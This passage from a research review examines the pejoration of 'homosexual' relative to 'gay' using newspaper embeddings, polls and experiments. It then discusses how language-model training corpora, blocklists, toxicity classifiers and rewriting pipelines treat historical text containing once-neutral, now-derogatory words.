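| Paragraph valence | rose | rose | fell, not significant (p = 0.078) |
| Writer's attitude, from verbs | rose | fell (p < 0.0001) | – |
| Valence of 500 neighbours | rose | fell slightly (p < 0.001) | – |
| Agency, from verbs | fell | fell faster (p < 0.001) | fell (p < 0.05) |
| Dominance of 500 neighbours | rose | no clear change (p = 0.65) | fell (p < 0.01) |
| Distance from disgust words | rose | no clear change (p = 0.54) | fell (p < 0.05) |
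| Distance from vermin words | rose | no clear change (p = 0.13) | – |

The difference between the two words is therefore better established than the decline of "homosexual". Paragraphs containing "homosexual" became more positive over the whole period. Their valence seems to have fallen after 2000, but chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 8 times in 100, and researchers usually require fewer than 5. The fall in agency and the shift towards disgust meet that threshold, but with so many measures and periods, one or two such results could easily be due to chance. The verbs and the 500 neighbours are stronger evidence of pejoration.

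Some of the changes are also small. The verb-based score for writers' attitudes toward "gay" rose by about 0.0011 a year, or 0.03 over the whole period, on a scale from −0.87 to 0.8. Agency changed more, with the share of verbs implying control falling by about 11 percentage points for "gay" and 23 for "homosexual".

### Quotations, topics and small numbers

"Homosexual" could appear in worse contexts because Times writers thought worse of the people they called homosexual, or because the newspaper quoted opponents of gay rights who used the word. Mendelsohn and colleagues did not remove quotations, so their main results cannot separate these explanations.

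They collected some evidence on the question when they checked their embedding measures against human judgement. For each measure, they chose 120 paragraphs containing "gay" or "homosexual", half from the most dehumanising end of the scale and half from the least. They sorted these by whether the most prominent view belonged to the author, someone quoted, or someone only mentioned. Three online workers then rated each paragraph. The ratings agreed with the measures for valence, disgust and vermin (p < 0.0001 for each) but not for dominance (p = 0.19). The gap in ratings between the two ends was widest when workers judged the people mentioned and narrowest when they judged the author.

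This suggests that the newspaper was mostly reporting other people's hostility, but it does not show that quotations explain the gap between "gay" and "homosexual", because the ratings did not compare the two words. A direct test would be to repeat the analysis without quotations and paraphrases.

The newspaper's style rules also affected the figures. In 1986, the Times did not yet use "gay" in its own voice, so the word appeared mainly in quotations and the names of organisations, which may be why its neighbours were so political. By 2013, the rules confined "homosexual" largely to sexual activity, clinical contexts and other people's words. Such a rule can lower a word's average valence even if no paragraph becomes more negative. Suppose that 1,000 paragraphs contain "homosexual". The average valence is 0.5 in the 200 where opponents of gay rights are speaking and 0.6 in the other 800,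 so the overall average is 0.58. If writers then switch to "gay" in 700 of those 800, the average for "homosexual" falls to 0.53.

That would make the figures poor evidence of the newspaper's attitude but still good evidence about the word. On the selection account, a word gets worse because friendly and neutral speakers stop using it. A reader of the Times in 2015 who saw "homosexual" mainly in statements by people who condemned homosexuality would have had reason to associate the word with them, whoever was responsible for the pattern.

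News topics are a more serious problem, because they can raise or lower a score even when attitudes haven't changed. The neighbours of "gay" were unusually negative in 1999, after the murder of the student Matthew Shepard, and again in 2014, when the Times reported on anti-gay laws in Uganda and Russia. In 1993, "homosexual" had unusually positive neighbours, such as "readiness" and "pledge", because of the debate over gay people in the military. Coverage of AIDS affects the disgust measure directly, since the list of disgust words includes terms for disease. Mendelsohn and colleagues think that declining coverage of the epidemic probably explains why the labels moved away from disgust so quickly in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

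Marriage has the opposite effect, because "marriage" and "couple" have high valence scores. Paragraphs about same-sex marriage therefore look positive even when they report opposition to it. For example, a 2003 paragraph about an event where only two of seven politicians clearly supported gay marriage scored 0.777. Marriage became a main topic of news about gay people, which probably raised the scores for "gay" more than those for "homosexual". Comparing the two words only in paragraphs on the same topic would show how much of the gap remains.

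The shortage of data matters most in the later years. In 2014, only 208 paragraphs contained "homosexual", compared with 3,669 for "gay", so a few long-running stories could have determined the word's position among the embeddings that year. The researchers averaged ten training runs for each year, but all ten used the same articles, so averaging reduced the randomness of training but not the influence of particular stories. The small numbers may also have hidden some change, because each year's embeddings started from those for the whole period, and training adjusts a rare word's embedding less often.

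None of these problems easily explains why "homosexual" scored worse than "gay" on all seven measures, but they make the size and timing of its decline uncertain.

### The valence scores of identity terms

The lexicon that supplied the valence scores has ratings for several identity terms, and these ratings are revealing in themselves.

| Word | Valence |
|---|---|
| transsexual | 0.264 |
| homosexual | 0.333 |
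| lesbian | 0.385 |
| gay | 0.388 |
| bisexual | 0.438 |
| heterosexual | 0.561 |
| person | 0.646 |
| man | 0.688 |
| woman | 0.865 |

Leaving these scores in the calculation would have lowered the valence of any paragraph that mentioned lesbians. Mendelsohn and colleagues attribute the low scores to bias among the people who rated the words, and removed the LGBTQ terms before calculating paragraph valence. The trends and the gap between "gay" and "homosexual" were roughly the same with or without the terms, but paragraphs about LGBTQ people were significantly more negative than paragraphs containing "American" only when the terms were left in. An analyst who used the lexicon as published would therefore have attributed some of the raters' prejudice to the newspaper.

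These raters also seem to have responded more to the group a word named than to the choice of name. They scored "homosexual" only 0.055 below "gay", but "gay" 0.173 below "heterosexual". This fits the contamination account, in which contempt for a group spreads to all its names. But a low rating is ambiguous, because one person might rate "transsexual" low out of dislike for transgender people, and another because they know that many transgender people find the word offensive.

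### Longer periods and other kinds of change

Thirty years of newspapers cover only the later part of the history of "homosexual". *The evolution of LGBT labelling words* (Shi and Lei, 2019, English Today) tracks such words over 150 years, almost back to Kertbeny's letter of 1868, and relates changes in their meaning to social and cultural change. Valence is harder to interpret over such a long period. A fall in the valence of "gay" over the 20th century would partly reflect the loss of the sense "cheerful", a change of denotation, so it would not show that the name for gay people had become more negative.

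Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, offer a way to keep such changes apart. They measure change along three dimensions:

- Sentiment is how positive or negative a word's contexts are. A fall is pejoration and a rise is amelioration.
- Breadth is how varied the contexts are. It rises when a word widens in meaning and falls when it narrows.
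- Intensity is how strong the emotions or phenomena connected with the word are.

To measure sentiment, they average the valence of the words within five places of the target word, counting each word as often as it occurs. The valence scores come from 1,827 American residents, who rated 13,915 words from 1 to 9. For breadth, they draw up to 50 sentences containing the word from each five-year period, turn each sentence into a list of numbers with a language model, and calculate the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between all pairs. They repeat the draw ten times. For intensity, they average how calm or agitated the surrounding words make people feel, and also count how often an adjective such as "severe" or "extreme" modifies the target. If speakers increasingly need to say "severe mental illness", "mental illness" alone has probably become milder.

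Baes and colleagues applied their framework to "mental health" and "mental illness", but it would also work well for an identity term such as "homosexual". The Times may have narrowed the word to sex and clinical matters, made its contexts more negative, or both. A sentiment score alone cannot distinguish these changes, because it also falls when a word narrows to unpleasant topics. The framework also measures medical language by the share of nearby words such as "diagnosis", "disorder" and "cure". Researchers could use this index to test GLAAD's claim that "homosexual" still suggests illness. They would need to replace the framework's count of adjectives such as "severe", which rarely modify "homosexual".

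### Polls and experiments on "homosexual" and "gay"

Surveys can measure how people react to a word, while text shows only where it occurs. In February 2010, CBS News and the New York Times polled 1,084 American adults by telephone, using two wordings to ask about military service. According to CBS News' *Support for Gays in the Military Depends on the Question* (2010), 59 percent favoured letting "homosexuals" serve, but 70 percent favoured letting "gay men and lesbians" serve. Support for letting them serve openly was 44 percent under the first wording and 58 percent under the second.

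The poll's 3-point margin of error applies to the whole sample, and differences between parts of it are less certain. If a random half of the sample heard each wording, the margin for each difference would be about 6 points, so gaps of 11 and 14 points would be too large to attribute to chance. But connotation might not explain the gaps entirely. "Gay men and lesbians" mentions women, while people often take "homosexuals" to mean men. Anyone more willing to accept lesbians than gay men in the army could therefore answer the two questions differently without disliking either word. The longer phrase also refers explicitly to "men", not only to a category. In a survey experiment, McCabe (2019), *Person-positivity bias, social category labels, and attitudes toward gays and lesbians*, found some support for the idea that people respond more warmly when wording personalises a group.

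Changes in wording can also distort trends. In 2009, 67 percent favoured letting "homosexuals" serve. With the same wording, support fell 8 points to 59 percent in 2010, but using the newer wording for 2010 would have shown a rise of 3 points. Gallup changed its long-running question from "homosexual relations" to "gay and lesbian relations" in 2008, so the new words could account for part of any later rise in acceptance.

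Later research examined who reacts to the label. In 2013, the psychologist Kimberly Rios published two experiments on right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to follow convention, obey established authorities and favour harshness towards people who defy them. The 62 participants in one experiment and 102 in the other answered questions about either "homosexuals" or "gay men and lesbians". Those who scored higher on authoritarianism expressed more prejudice against "homosexuals" but not significantly more against "gay men and lesbians".

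Crawford, Brandt and colleagues (2015), in *Right-Wing Authoritarianism Predicts Prejudice Equally Toward "Gay Men and Lesbians" and "Homosexuals"*, could not reproduce Rios's finding. They ran four new experiments with 195 to 246 heterosexual participants each, two of them close copies of Rios's, and analysed an experiment in a national survey. Of 23 tests, one was significant in Rios's direction, one came close, two were significant in the opposite direction, and 19 showed no significant effect. They then combined these studies with Rios's two and 12 earlier samples of their own. Authoritarianism correlated with prejudice at 0.47 for "gay men and lesbians" or "gays and lesbians" and at 0.45 for "homosexuals", a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.81).

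The most likely explanation is that Rios's samples were too small. Crawford and colleagues admit that they also cannot rule out a change in American opinion between Rios's data, from 2010 and 2011, and most of theirs. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 42 percent in 2010 to 57 percent in 2015. But a general rise in acceptance would not obviously make authoritarians more hostile to "gay men and lesbians", and earlier studies had already found this hostility.

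The national survey was the 2012 American National Election Study, which asked respondents whether "homosexuals" or "gays and lesbians", with the term chosen at random, should be protected from job discrimination and allowed to serve in the military. The political scientists Brianna Smith, Matthew Motta and colleagues analysed the same experiment in *"Gay" or "Homosexual"?* (2018) and concluded that the label matters, but only for some people. They measured authoritarianism with four questions about the qualities respondents wanted in children, such as obedience or self-reliance.

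In her summary of the study, Smith reports that among born-again Christians asked about "homosexuals", opposition to the two policies was 21 percent higher at the top of the authoritarianism scale than at the bottom, compared with 8 percent higher among everyone else. Motta (2017), in *Are 'gay' and 'homosexual' the same?*, adds that the increase was 16 percent among people who did not personally know anyone attracted to the same sex. When the question was about "gays and lesbians", neither religion nor knowing someone attracted to the same sex affected how authoritarians answered.

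The reanalysis by Crawford and colleagues, which covered 2,477 heterosexual respondents, does not quite contradict this. On a four-point scale of opposition, the most authoritarian respondents scored 0.72 points higher than the least authoritarian when asked about "homosexuals", and 0.52 higher when asked about "gays and lesbians". The difference of 0.20 is in the direction Smith expected, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.46, so it could be zero. An effect confined to born-again Christians, or to people without gay acquaintances, could disappear in an average over everyone. Such an effect could also be due to chance, because the more ways researchers divide a sample, the more likely they are to find a group in which the label seems to matter. Both analyses used the same respondents, so only a new sample could settle the question.

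The two summaries by the study's researchers also differ in emphasis. Motta writes that "homosexual" was associated with lower support for LGBT rights, subject to these conditions. Smith stresses that the word does not make everyone more negative and may reduce opposition among people low in authoritarianism. Crawford and colleagues' figures fit Smith's version better, since the label had no significant effect on average opposition in the survey or on average prejudice in any of their four new experiments. The 2010 poll, by contrast, found large gaps. One possible reason is that the military ban was still in force in early 2010 and had ended by the 2012 survey. Wording may matter more while a policy is in dispute.

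Pew Research Center's *How question wording affects polling on the morality of homosexuality* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that varied a different part of the phrase. It surveyed 8,937 American adults in May 2025. When asked about "homosexuality", 39 percent called it morally wrong, compared with 41 percent when asked about "homosexual behavior", a difference that was not statistically significant. This result gives little support to some writers' view that "homosexual" has a worse reputation than "gay" partly because it contains the word "sex". If they were right, one might expect more disapproval of a phrase that draws attention to sexual acts. The evidence is indirect, because both versions contained "homosexual" and neither mentioned "gay".

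### How lesbian and gay people react

Most of these surveys measured what the public, or only heterosexual people, thought of the group. Matsick, Kruk and colleagues (2022), in *Extending the Social Category Label Effect to Stigmatized Groups*, asked lesbian and gay people about the label itself. In one experiment, 332 people, about a third of them lesbian or gay, considered a form that asked for their sexual orientation. Lesbian and gay participants reacted less positively when the form used "homosexual" instead of "lesbian/gay", while heterosexual participants mostly did not mind. In another experiment, with 293 participants, lesbian and gay people also reacted less positively to a person who used "homosexual".

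Part of the explanation was that they thought such a person less inclusive and less active in support of LGBTQ people, which is the kind of inference the selection account predicts. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and the explanation rests on a statistical link between participants' own ratings, which cannot show that the judgement of the speaker came first. Still, the contrast with heterosexual participants suggests that a word can become less acceptable to the people it names while most others notice nothing wrong with it, a change that a poll of the general public could easily miss.

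In a third experiment, 206 people, nearly all from sexual minorities, filled in standard psychological questionnaires containing either "homosexual" or "lesbian and gay". The wording made no difference, although Matsick and colleagues had expected "homosexual" to make participants feel worse. Participants may have assumed that the researchers had taken the wording from an older questionnaire and so, in Bolinger's terms, had not freely chosen it.

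## Old texts in training data: what models learn and what filters remove

Researchers who measure pejoration know the date of each newspaper article or survey answer, but language models are usually trained on text without dates. A pretraining corpus may contain a psychiatric manual from 1952, a gay rights leaflet from 1972 and forum posts from last year. What a model learns about the word "homosexual" therefore depends on how much text the corpus holds from each period and on which texts the developers filtered out.

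### How a model blends a word's periods

To predict what comes after a word, a model in effect averages over the periods in which people wrote it:

P(next words | word) = sum over all periods of P(period | word) × P(next words | word, period)

The first term is the share of the word's occurrences that come from a given period. The second is how often those next words followed the word in that period.

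In a hypothetical training set, 30 percent of the passages containing "homosexual" date from before 1990, and 20 percent of these are hostile to gay people. Of the later passages, 60 percent are hostile, because most friendly writers have switched to "gay". A model with no other context would produce a hostile continuation 48 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6). That rate is far too high for a text from 1970, when 20 percent were hostile, and too low for one from 2020, when 60 percent were.

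Clues to a passage's date reduce the error. If the passage mentions a politician whose name is nine times as common in older passages as in newer ones, the probability that it is old rises from 30 to 79 percent, and the expected share of hostile continuations falls to 28 percent. The blending is therefore worst in short passages that contain no such clues.

Old texts in training data affect how models learn some kinds of pejoration more than others. Nearby words such as "winter" or "liberal" usually show which sense of "snowflake" a writer meant, whatever the year. But "homosexual" refers to the same people in a medical paper from 1950 and a sermon from 2020, so a model has to infer whether the word is neutral or derogatory from the date or the writer's attitude.

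Developers often don't know when the texts in their training data were written. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated the dates of pages in C4, a corpus of English web pages that Google researchers had used to train the language model T5. They dated pages by when the Internet Archive first saved them, although the Archive had saved only about 65 percent of the pages. In a sample of a million addresses, 92 percent of the estimated dates fell between 2011 and 2019. The text itself may be older, because an 1890 novel posted online gets the date its page was first saved.

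Dodge and colleagues also found signs that a model picks up associations from its training corpus. They put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model built on T5. Each question compared two ethnic groups, for example by asking whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver, and gave no information that could settle the answer. The model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab". In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not retrain the model on other text to test the cause. If the corpus is the cause, as it appears to be, then text from different decades should also produce different associations,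 as text from different newspapers would.

### Reading today's connotation into the past

The same formula explains the opposite error, in which a model applies a word's recent connotation to old texts. If nearly all of the word's occurrences in the corpus are recent, that connotation dominates the average. Franzese and colleagues, who compiled the HALTT list, warn that models make this error, and blame both recent web text and the safety training that developers add after pretraining.

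Their support for this claim is thin. The 2025 paper they cite, by Yaqi Zhang, Viktor Hangya and Alexander Fraser, studies how readily different kinds of model label text as abusive, not how models judge the past. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of the field, reports that models trained to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, tend to miss abuse because most of their training examples were harmless. In contrast, models further trained on human ratings of their answers, such as LLaMA-2, tend to label harmless text as abusive.

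An oversensitive model would probably flag old neutral uses of a word too, but because it flags too much in general, not because it has learned the word's history wrongly. The models that miss abuse would make the opposite mistake. Both examples are also several model generations old. The claim is still plausible because it follows from how models learn, but it needs a direct test. Researchers could show a model sentences from years in which dictionaries record only a neutral sense, with and without the date, and count how often it labels the word derogatory.

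The way Franzese and colleagues built their list provides some indirect evidence. They reduced 21,263 candidates to 19 words in five steps:

1. They removed plurals, very short words and words without a structured Wiktionary entry, which left 6,696.
2. They kept words that had both a derogatory and a neutral sense and were neither too rare nor too common in their two text collections, which left 2,503.
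3. A small language model read each word's definitions without seeing the word, and judged whether they included both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning. This left 522.
4. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models, Pro and Flash, went through the 522 words in two roles, once as a linguist of the early 20th century and once as a present-day specialist in online abuse. The researchers kept words that a model called hateful in only one of the roles, provided that both models had picked them out, which left 23.
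5. The researchers read definitions and sample sentences for these and rejected four, including "troll" and "yahoo".

The third step shows how much the wording of a request matters. When the researchers added two worked examples and quotations from the dictionary, the same small model kept 2,427 of the 2,503 words instead of 522. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* reports a similar problem with sentences, where a model may call the same veiled insult harmful or neutral depending on the prompt template.

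The fourth step gives some evidence on whether the models project today's connotations onto the past. If they always did, the two roles would produce the same list. The lists differed, so the models can separate the periods at least sometimes. However, the instructions for the historical role stated that words like "retarded" and "snowflake" were not offensive, so the presence of these two words among the final 19 shows only that the models followed the instructions. "Snowflake" was also one of five words that the researchers tracked to check that the procedure kept genuine cases, which weakens that check.

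The results also varied a great deal from run to run. On average, two runs of the same model overlapped by about 20 percent, and single runs of the two different models overlapped by only about 5 percent. If overlap means the share of all the listed words that appear on both lists, two lists of ten words would have three or four in common at 20 percent and one at 5 percent.

Pooling ten runs gave 48 words for Gemini 3 Pro and 36 for Flash, with 23 in common. Two random selections of those sizes from 522 words would have about three in common (48 × 36 / 522), so the models were responding to real properties of the words. But a chatbot's answer to a single query about whether a word was offensive in 1920 deserves little trust.

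### Models trained on dated text

A researcher can avoid both errors by training a separate model on each period. Franzese and colleagues cite a recent example, a 2026 study in which Elisabeth Fittschen's group pretrained language models on text divided by period to discover changes in language. A model whose training text stops in 1914 cannot have learned the political insult "snowflake", and comparing it with a model of a later period could reveal when a word's connotation changed.

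Training one model on dated texts from many periods works less well. ChronoBerg, released by Niharika Hegde's group in 2025, is a corpus of English books spanning about 250 years. Franzese and colleagues cite it for the finding that models trained across such long periods have difficulty capturing changing norms and discriminatory language that depends on the period. One possible reason is that a single model has to fit every period with the same parameters, so dates help only if the model learns to use them.

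*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), assembled at the French company PleIAs, is probably the largest source of material for period models. It contains about two trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), all out of copyright or under open licences. One of its six parts, Open Culture, consists of books and periodicals, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. The corpus records the year each of these documents was created, so a developer can leave out everything after a chosen date.

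Langlais and colleagues trained two models on Common Corpus, but neither is a period model, because both also learned from computer code, recent science and Wikipedia. The main obstacle to building a period model is that there is too little text. Recent large models learn from 14 to 36 trillion tokens, and Langlais and colleagues say that even all of Common Corpus is enough only for small models. Keeping only the texts from before a cut-off date would leave much less.

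A model trained only on text from one period would also learn that period's prejudices. If the text ended in 1914, the word "homosexual" would probably appear mostly in medical and legal writing, where doctors called gay people degenerate. The model would be useful for studying how people used the word, but unsuitable for answering a gay teenager's questions.

### The C4 blocklist

Filtering also changes the average, because a filter rarely removes the same share of every kind of text. The best-documented case is C4. Its makers started from an April 2019 snapshot of the web and discarded every page that contained a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". The list, which includes slurs but also the word "sex", was originally drawn up to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

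Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced it from 395 million documents to 365 million (8 percent) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21 percent), so the removed documents were on average about three times as long as those that stayed. We would expect this from a rule that discards a whole document for a single listed word, because longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word.

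Much of the removed text was not pornography. Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

They then measured which groups of people the removed documents mentioned, using pointwise mutual information:

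PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

The PMI is 0 if the blocklist removes documents that mention a group at the same rate as documents overall, and positive if it removes them at a higher rate. If it removed 8 percent of all documents but 24 percent of those with "lesbian", the ratio would be 3 and the PMI, using base-2 logarithms, about 1.6.

Of the 22 sets of terms checked, those for sexual orientation had the highest values, above those for race and ethnicity. They included "heterosexual" as well as "lesbian", "gay", "homosexual" and "bisexual". Since "heterosexual" is not derogatory, the words' connotations cannot fully explain the result. A more likely explanation is that pages about sexual orientation often contain "sex", if only in the phrase "same-sex marriage".

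Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22 percent of those with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several concerned same-sex marriage or dating. If they read 50 documents for each word, as the percentages suggest, the true figures could range from about 13 to 35 percent for "lesbian" and 24 to 50 percent for "gay". Most of the sampled documents did contain offensive or sexual material, but the blocklist also wrongly removed those from which a model could have learned the ordinary, respectable use of the words.

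The program that divides text into tokens for T5 took its vocabulary from the corpus filtered with the list. Because "sex" did not occur there as a separate word, the program splits it into "s" and "ex". The list also removed 42 percent of documents that a statistical model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2 percent of those it classed as White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using blocklists on web text, partly because the offensiveness of a word depends on who uses it and where.

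### What later filters remove

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the ways of keeping harmful text out of training data into eight types. Developers trained early models such as BERT on sources they trusted, such as Wikipedia and books, without any filter for harm. Later teams used word lists, lists of banned websites, toxicity classifiers or human reviewers, and some published both the filter and the data. More recent reports tend to give few details. Google's report on its Gemini models mentions safety filtering under the company's own policies, and the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 do not describe a filter for harmful content. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the filters behind most leading models treat identity terms.

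Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven reproducible filters on web pages from August 2024. They drew five samples of about 103,000 documents each, found the people named in them and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database derived from Wikidata. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The figures are the percentages of mentions that each filter removed.

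| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API (classifier) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText (classifier) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
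| Similarity to pages recommended on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and classifiers always affect women most. This is clear for the C4 list, FastText and profanity-check, but less clear for Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, where the largest gap is 0.02 percentage points. The Hatebase list removed mentions of post-colonial men slightly more often than mentions of Western women. Pornography explains part of the pattern, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequent occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

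The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. The most frequent matches from the C4 list were sexual words, whereas the Hatebase matches included "slave" and even "married to". Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that FastText flagged. A developer who chooses a classifier is therefore also choosing a definition of harm, perhaps unknowingly.

The last two filters in the table remove text that does not resemble a chosen example of good writing. They removed far more text than the others, but they were more likely to keep harmful sentences than ordinary ones. The Wikipedia filter kept 85 percent of all sentences and over 90 percent of those that the word lists and classifiers had flagged. The other filter kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69 percent of the flagged ones.

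None of this directly shows what happens to identity terms. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted named individuals, and they acknowledge that texts refer to vulnerable groups in many other ways. Their figures would exclude a page about "lesbians" or "homosexuals" that named nobody. They also did not examine sexual orientation. The C4 audit is still the better evidence on that, although it concerns a filter from 2019.

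### Why web-trained classifiers fail on historical text

Toxicity classifiers usually learn from recent online comments, and they make systematic errors even there. Old text adds further problems, as Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found when they ran an existing classifier on public-domain documents from Common Corpus. The classifier scored texts from 0 to 1, and these were among those it rated as extremely toxic:

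- A newspaper report of a man who killed his mother while drunk scored 0.99. It describes violence at length but does not approve of it.
- Three verses from the Bible about permitted food and tithes scored 0.99, although they contain no violence or insult.
- A French account of the inscription on a church bell, mostly in capitals and full of scanning errors, scored 0.97.

Arnett and colleagues suggest that the archaic language of the Bible verses caused the high score. A classifier learns which features separate toxic from harmless comments in its training examples, and "thou shalt" hardly occurs in either kind, so it has not learned how to score such a text. Capitals can also mislead it, because they often mean shouting in present-day comments but are the usual style for inscriptions on bells. The classifier also reacted to single words such as "fear" and "army", which are common in violent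 texts and in many others.

Most old documents enter a corpus through optical character recognition, software that converts page images to text and often misreads worn type. Arnett and colleagues cite research by Nadav Borenstein's group that found these errors make toxicity classifiers less accurate.

Changes in meaning affect blocklists most directly. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues often found the word "bitch", and it always referred to a female dog or another animal. A blocklist based on today's insults would remove all of those articles. It could also remove harmless uses of "retarded". Franzese and colleagues counted that word 12,160 times in American newspapers from before 1965, where writers could use it for anything slow or delayed.

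These mistakes change what a model learns. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a web-trained filter removes half of the older passages containing "homosexual" and a tenth of the later ones. The older passages then make up 19 percent of the total instead of 30, and the average share of hostile continuations rises from 48 to 52 percent. A filter meant to make the model less hostile would have made its continuations of this word more hostile, because it removed so many of the neutral old uses.

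### Toxic Commons and Celadon

To replace the unsuitable classifier, Arnett and colleagues built one for historical text. They first rated a handful of passages by hand, on a scale from 0 to 3, for violence and four kinds of bias: by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A 0 means the text is neutral or only reports stereotypes or violence, and a 3 means it openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. They then tried several language models as raters and chose Meta's Llama 3.1 because its scores were closest to their own. They used it to rate two million passages in nine languages, which became the ToxicCommons dataset. They trained Celadon, a much smaller classifier that runs 40 times as fast, on about 640,000 of these passages.

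The raters deliberately ignored slurs and other offensive words and scored only what a passage said about people. One late 19th-century American newspaper item uses a racial slur while discussing a Black politician's attempt to win a seat in Congress. The researchers gave it a 3 for racial bias because it describes how others would keep him out of office over his race, and their explanation does not mention the slur.

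This rule suits the history of pejoration well, since a respectful article from 1900 that calls people "colored" does not get a worse score just because the word later became offensive. But the rule could also give a 0 to a passage whose only hostility is the use of a slur where a polite name was available, even though that choice was evidence of contempt at the time.

Celadon's published accuracy is hard to interpret. For disability, it agreed with the correct score 98.5 percent of the time, but 97.9 percent of the training passages had a score of 0, so a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well. Arnett and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are misleading. On a weighted measure that accounts for how rare high scores are, Celadon scored about 70 to 75 percent, depending on the category. The "correct" scores came from Llama, so even this figure measures Celadon's agreement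 with Llama rather than with a historian. The researchers had checked Llama against only about 15 passages.

What happens to a passage depends on its total score across the five categories:

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 4 to 6, or a single 3 | Keep, with a content warning |
| 7 or more | Rewrite |

The thresholds are lenient because Arnett and colleagues did not want to lose scarce historical text or its character. But because the category scores are added together, the total depends more on how many kinds of prejudice a text contains than on how severe the worst of them is. No category can contribute more than 3, so a passage needs points in at least three of them to reach 7. An article that called for violence against gay people and had no other fault would score 3 for sexuality and 3 for violence, a total of 6, and would stay in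 the corpus with a warning. An article that was only somewhat prejudiced about race, gender, religion and disability could score 8 and be rewritten.

### Keeping, removing, labelling or rewriting

Keeping an old text unchanged preserves everything a model could learn from it about a word's history, including who used the word with contempt and who did not, but the model may repeat the contempt. Langlais and colleagues expect this to happen if developers train on public-domain texts without filtering them, since many of these texts are at least 80 years old and do not meet present-day ethical standards. Keeping the text also does not prevent a model from mixing up a word's meanings from different periods.

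Filtering out derogatory text reduces the risk that a model will repeat it, but even a perfect filter leaves the model with few examples of how people once expressed contempt, so it may fail to recognise it. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre's group which found that models trained on filtered text were worse at identifying toxic text. A filter that works badly also removes neutral uses, such as the newspaper articles about dogs. Developers can replace lost web pages with similar recent ones, but the supply of 19th-century text is limited to what people wrote, kept and scanned.

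Rewriting does the most damage to the historical record. Arnett and colleagues describe a procedure in which Llama 3.1 is instructed to remove all toxicity from a text while staying as close as possible to the original style and word choice. If a passage contains only contempt, Llama rewrites the whole passage to oppose the prejudice. A model trained on the result would learn from 19th-century prose that expresses opinions the original author rejected.

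Even a light rewrite can falsify the history of a word. If a program changed "homosexuals" to "gay men" in a medical paper from 1950, the corpus would contain a use of "gay" that no doctor would have written then. The program would also have replaced a word that was not an insult in 1950. Rewriting makes more sense for a model that only has to write pleasant period prose than for one that must accurately reproduce what people said.

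Correcting scanning errors carries a smaller version of this risk. Langlais and colleagues repair damaged text with a language model called OCRonos. They say it rarely changes correct words but acts more like a rewriting tool on badly damaged pages. If a rare old word is hard to read, such a model could replace it with a more likely modern one.

Labelling keeps the original words and adds information about them. The simplest label is the year. If "1950" appears before a text, a model does not have to infer the period and can in principle learn what each word conveyed at the time. Adding the year takes almost no work where a library has recorded it, and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the text.

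Content warnings give more information but are less reliable. Arnett and colleagues use Llama to write warnings that give ethical, cultural, legal or moral reasons why a passage may be harmful, or state that it is not. Llama was trained mostly on recent text, so if Franzese and colleagues are right about such models, some warnings will treat a word that was neutral when the passage was written as an insult, and a model trained on those warnings will learn to do the same.

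People can label words more carefully, but they too have trouble with words whose meanings have changed. In a pilot for *An Annotation Protocol for Diachronic Evaluation of Semantic Drift in Disability Sources* (Jain, Di Bonaventura and colleagues, 2025), five researchers read terms for disabled people, such as "cripple" and "demented", in books and manuscripts and marked each use as derogatory or not. They found this two-way choice too crude. "Demented" often appeared in medical texts as a classification that doctors of the time accepted but readers would now find stigmatising, and "cripple" was sometimes a plain description and sometimes part of a harsh passage.

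Jain and colleagues replaced the two labels with a five-point scale:

1. Neutral, and still acceptable today.
2. Outdated but neutral.
3. Mildly pejorative or stigmatising.
4. Strongly pejorative or insulting.
5. Highly offensive or dehumanising.

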